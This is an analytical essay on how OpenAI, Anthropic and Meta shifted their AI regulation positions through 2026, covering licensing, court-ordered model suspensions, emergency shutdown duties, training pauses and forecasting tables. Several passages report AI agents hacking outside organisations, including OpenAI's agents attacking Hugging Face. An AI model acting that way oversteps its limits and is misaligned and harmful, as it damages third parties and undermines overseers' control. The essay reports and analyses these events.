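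OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. In September 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" a few days after OpenAI released its most powerful model, MyJoyOnline reported.

Staff can also change what their employer's rivals want. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He claims those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice just to show they would fit in at Anthropic, so rivals could get a false impression of how much recruits care about it.

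Companies also fit their proposals to the audience. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered state agencies to recommend further safety measures for the most powerful AI systems. *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ*, a Russian news report on the companies' submissions, describes Anthropic's proposal to pay independent evaluators from a common state-run fund. The draft bill that Anthropic was showing to Congress that month would let developers pay their evaluators directly, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An analyst who read only one of these documents would misjudge how much independence Anthropic insists on.

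Events can also change how a firm sees its interests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures made between July and September 2026 that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had hacked into outside organisations. Before that summer, executives could treat such an accident as hypothetical.

A share offering changes whose reactions matter to a firm. Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November and raised about $81 billion. Since then, investors have been able to respond to a safety decision within minutes by buying or selling shares. Executives of a listed company also risk lawsuits if they mislead shareholders, which may make some of Anthropic's future statements more reliable than its earlier ones.

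### OpenAI's route from licences to shutdown duties

In May 2023 Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. This is a 5 on the five-point scale for control over releases. Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the most powerful systems must have "strong public oversight". They also suggested limiting how fast frontier capability could grow each year. The Decoder reported that they did not want similar standards for much weaker systems.

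Two years later Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead. OpenAI had already asked the White House for preemption of state AI laws. In August 2025 Chris Lehane urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. These positions belong at 1 or 2.

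In 2026 the company moved back towards supporting binding rules, though not licences. In its June blueprint, it accepted compulsory federal testing without a power to block, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters.

According to the Russian report, OpenAI said in its 20 October submission to California that the law should require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arose. The company objected to the term "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Developers might have to stop a training run, isolate an agent, cut off its tools or network access, or suspend a service.

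Whoever controlled an operation would be responsible for it, whether that was the developer, the supplier of computing power or the company using the model. OpenAI pointed out that a developer cannot always switch off copies of an open-weight model on someone else's machines. It also proposed yearly compliance audits, and separate technical evaluations when serious risks arose during training, testing or internal use. Under its proposal, California would write common standards with NIST, the federal standards institute.

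On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The two men suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. They presented the idea as a basis for shared industry standards, which leaves open who could refuse a developer permission to continue.

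OpenAI's changes follow the political climate fairly closely, which fits Hacker and Pierson's explanation well. Congress was eager to regulate in 2023, the administration opposed regulation in 2025, and by late 2026 several states had passed laws and voters had elected a Congress more likely to act. Growing evidence of danger could also explain OpenAI's position in 2026, but it explains its position in 2025 less well, because models had become more capable since 2023. For it to hold in 2025, OpenAI's executives would have to have become more confident about control over those two years, as Kwon's remark suggests some had.

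OpenAI's position on who should decide on releases was more stable. Altman's 2025 testimony, the June blueprint and the California submission all stopped short of giving a government agency the final decision. An analyst would have forecast OpenAI's reaction to a bill better from this position than from the company's general support for regulation. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also commits itself to being "prepared to update our positions as we learn more".

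### Anthropic and the power to halt a model

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs the safeguards on its own models, and dropped its pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, according to press reports, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. From June it gave different answers at different times and to different audiences about who else should be able to halt a model.

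| Date in 2026 | Text and audience | Who could halt a model | State law |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Framework, for policymakers | The government, with several possible procedures | No preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong |
| September | Amodei's essay, for the public | Companies and governments would agree on limits, with outside evaluators checking safety | No position recorded |
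| September–October | Draft federal bill, for Congress | A federal court in Washington, if the Commerce Department asked it to | Federal law would displace state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports |
| 15 October | Submission, for California | A court, if the state attorney general asked it to | California should adopt new powers |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay, for the public | Regulators | States could go further than federal law in most areas |

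The September entry is the vaguest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits, with government help where the law prevented this. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes checkpoints at which a developer would need evidence that a model had specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. That description doesn't specify whether a company, an evaluator or an official would make the decision.

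The draft bill is much more precise. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it runs to 37 pages and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The bill also has a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would grade the models every 180 days, and the court could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. The draft was unfinished, with three possible titles and an empty findings section. Rijo could not confirm its origin because the text never mentions Anthropic, but The News International reports that the company confirmed it was circulating the draft.

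Critics focused on how difficult a suspension would be. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm from leaving the model running (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

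Bullock's apparent view also depends on which report an analyst reads. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* quotes him calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He could hold all these opinions at once, but an analyst who saw only one article could misclassify him as a supporter or opponent.

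The federal draft conflicts most sharply with Anthropic's California submission. Anthropic asked the state to let its attorney general seek a temporary suspension of a model's deployment, internal use or further development once independent evaluators had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. Hashim reports that the federal draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on those grounds. If both proposals had passed, federal law would probably have overridden California's new power almost immediately.

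Anthropic may have wanted state powers only until a federal law replaced them, which would fit its June framework. It may also have written the two documents for different people and purposes. After the leak, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the preemption wording "not precise enough". The company told lawmakers it would rewrite the wording, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

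By 30 November Amodei was asking for more, proposing that regulators be able to block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. He wanted federal law to be a floor, and recalled that he had publicly fought the 2025 attempt at preemption. His proposal would score 4 on the five-point scale if regulators could act without a court, compared with 3 for the October draft.

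### What the delays cost

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, is stronger evidence than the essay announcing it. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and planned to move more than 100 others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of progress lost in 2026 would equal about twelve weeks of progress in 2025.

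The February policy would also have led an analyst to expect no delay, unless Anthropic thought it had a significant lead. That is doubtful, because the leading developers are so close together.

But smaller-scale research continued during the delay and will recover some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei also described the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls it hopelessly inadequate to wait 14 days before letting a new model help build its successors. Even on his optimistic assumption that six more generations of models remain before AI reaches a critical level, the waits would add only 84 days.

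The stock market's reaction makes the cost harder to judge. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, which added roughly $200 billion to its value, given that the company was worth around $1.3 trillion at about that time. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was also facing mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally. A company that cared only about its share price and reputation might have made the same announcement if it had foreseen this reaction.

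Whether a decision is a costly signal depends on the loss executives expected when they made it. Amodei could not have been sure of a reward, and some of the rise may have come from other news or a general recovery in AI shares. An analyst could compare Anthropic's shares with those of similar companies that day, and look for board papers or investor briefings that estimated the effect in advance.

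OpenAI also accepted delays. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", and it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. These delays probably hurt its business, but OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, so it had less choice than Anthropic, which said no incident had prompted its own delay. OpenAI also promised to publish its perplexity results over time, which could help competitors judge its progress.

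Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies cited their own pauses when they called for tighter rules. An analyst should therefore not count a pause and the accompanying appeal as two independent pieces of evidence.

### Meta's move away from open models

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models were the way forward for AI, and said Meta could afford to publish its models' weights because it did not make money by selling access to the models. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta launched its leading model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights, but in August it released another model, Muse Glimmer, with open weights.

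Meta's interest in profit can explain both its policy of releasing free models and its later move to a closed one. Free models were useful while Meta earned its money from advertising and wanted outside developers to build on its technology. A closed model became more attractive once Meta was spending heavily to catch up with rivals that sold access to theirs. An analyst who had recorded "open models" as an interest in 2024 would have mistaken a business strategy for a lasting goal.

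The change also affects what analysts can infer about a firm's position from the burdens a measure would impose on it. Open weights seemed to explain why Meta refused the EU code in 2025, but this explanation became much weaker when Meta closed its leading model. If open weights had been the main obstacle, Meta should since have become more willing to accept monitoring duties. It rejected pre-release review in 2026, which suggests that it had other objections, perhaps to delay or to government control in general.

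### Fixed interests in new circumstances

Amodei offers a simpler explanation for Anthropic's changes: the company wanted the same thing throughout, but the facts changed. In 2023, he writes, a slowdown made little sense because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind in 2026 because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. In June, Anthropic had given a similar reason for moving from transparency to binding rules. It said that nobody could specify the risks well enough to legislate against them in 2023 and 2024, but that the cyber risk was plain by 2026.

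This account is coherent, and the draft bill fits it better than critics acknowledge. Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, eight days after OpenAI published its blueprint. The administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, and export controls cut off access to two of its models on 12 June. A company that feared both dangerous models and a hostile government might well want a court to check the government's decisions. Amodei's June essay called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", so this concern predates the export controls.

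The same explanation works less well for November. Trump was still president, but Amodei now wanted regulators to be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. Perhaps he expected the new Congress to write better safeguards, or perhaps an essay commits the company to less than a bill does. But if an analyst can explain every change of position by finding some new circumstance, no change could count as evidence against the assumption of fixed interests.

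The table sets out evidence that could help to separate the explanations.

| Evidence | If interests were fixed | If the company was learning what it wanted | If it was adjusting to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal papers from before a change | The same aims, with conditions for changing policy | No settled view, or several | Private opposition to the rule |
| A strict law becomes less likely, but the risks stay the same | Support continues | Support may continue or change as talks go on | Support fades |
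| New research shows that models are safer than expected | Support for strict rules falls | The effect depends on what executives conclude | Little change while pressure continues |
| Proposals to different governments | Differences follow a stated condition | Details conflict without an obvious reason | Proposals are stricter where a law is more likely |

The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's support for SB 53 in 2025 counts against the idea that it only adjusts to pressure, while its tougher proposals in California, which has a record of passing AI laws, count slightly in favour. The rewritten preemption clause suggests that Anthropic was still working out the details, as Woll would predict. If the next draft of the bill lets an agency halt a model without going to court, that would suggest the November essay was a guide to policy, whereas keeping the court and barring every other agency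 would suggest the essay described an ideal that Anthropic was not ready to put into law.

Internal documents would be better evidence, since they could show what executives wanted before an incident or a bill gave them reason to change their minds. Outsiders seldom see these documents, though lawsuits and congressional investigations sometimes make them public.

### Repairing the table of actors

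An analyst can keep the table of actors and still make forecasts that depend less on stable interests. The first change is to list separately the people or units within a company that state their own positions, and to give each entry a condition and an expiry date. The entries below use the five-point scale for control over releases. The ranges and dates are judgements as of early December 2026.

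| Entry | Range | Condition or gap | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chief executive | 3–4 | Wants rules for all frontier developers | 31 January 2027, when pretraining may have begun |
| Anthropic, federal affairs | 3 | Preemption wording under revision | When the next draft appears |
| OpenAI, chief executive and policy staff | 2 | Unclear who would enforce capability thresholds | 28 February 2027 |
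| OpenAI, chief scientist | Blank | Wants caution, and signed the employee letter on pacing | After his next statement, or if he leaves |
| Meta, chief executive | 1 | Fears losing America's lead | Next frontier release |

The right lifespan for an entry depends on how often a company changes its mind. If changes arrive at a steady rate *r*, the probability that an entry is still correct after time *t* is:

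probability = *e*^(−*rt*)

Anthropic's position on halting models changed once or twice between 10 June and 30 November, depending on whether the October draft counts as a change or as a choice among the June options. If changes continued at that rate, an entry recording the position would have about a 59 per cent chance of still being accurate after three months, or 35 per cent if there were two changes in the 5.7-month period. One or two events are too few to establish a reliable rate, but they are reason enough to check a six-month-old entry before using it.

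An analyst can use ranges to show how much this uncertainty matters. The earlier example of the compromise model used invented scores, with Anthropic at 90 and OpenAI at 55, and predicted an outcome of 44.9. If Anthropic's position could be anywhere from 60 to 90 and OpenAI's anywhere from 30 to 80, the outcome could fall between 35 and 50. The lower figure suggests a weak form of testing and the higher one suggests mandatory testing, so the analyst should report both.

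Evidence that requires a company to give something up should count for more than a statement. An analyst can weigh evidence by multiplying the starting odds of a forecast by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the forecast comes true divided by its probability if it does not. Suppose the analyst starts at even odds that Anthropic will endorse a bill with an agency veto by the end of June 2027. The November essay and the delay together might deserve a ratio of 1.5, and the October draft a ratio of 0.5, which would give odds of 0.75 to 1, or a probability of 43 per cent.

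The analyst should also decide in advance which events would reopen an entry before it expires:

- A model causes serious harm outside its developer, or a government suspends one.
- A company sells shares, or its share price falls by more than a fifth in a month.
- A chief executive, chief scientist or head of policy leaves.
- A company starts or stops publishing the weights of its leading model.
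- A developer circulates a new legislative text, or Congress amends one that it has supported.
- A company resumes work that it had paused, or extends the pause.

For each event, the analyst should record which entry it would change and in which direction. For example, the analyst should lower the estimated probability that Anthropic will support a strict law if the company starts pretraining in January without showing that its safeguards have improved, and raise it if the company extends the delay while its rivals carry on. Writing this down before January prevents the analyst from deciding afterwards that either outcome fits Anthropic's interests.
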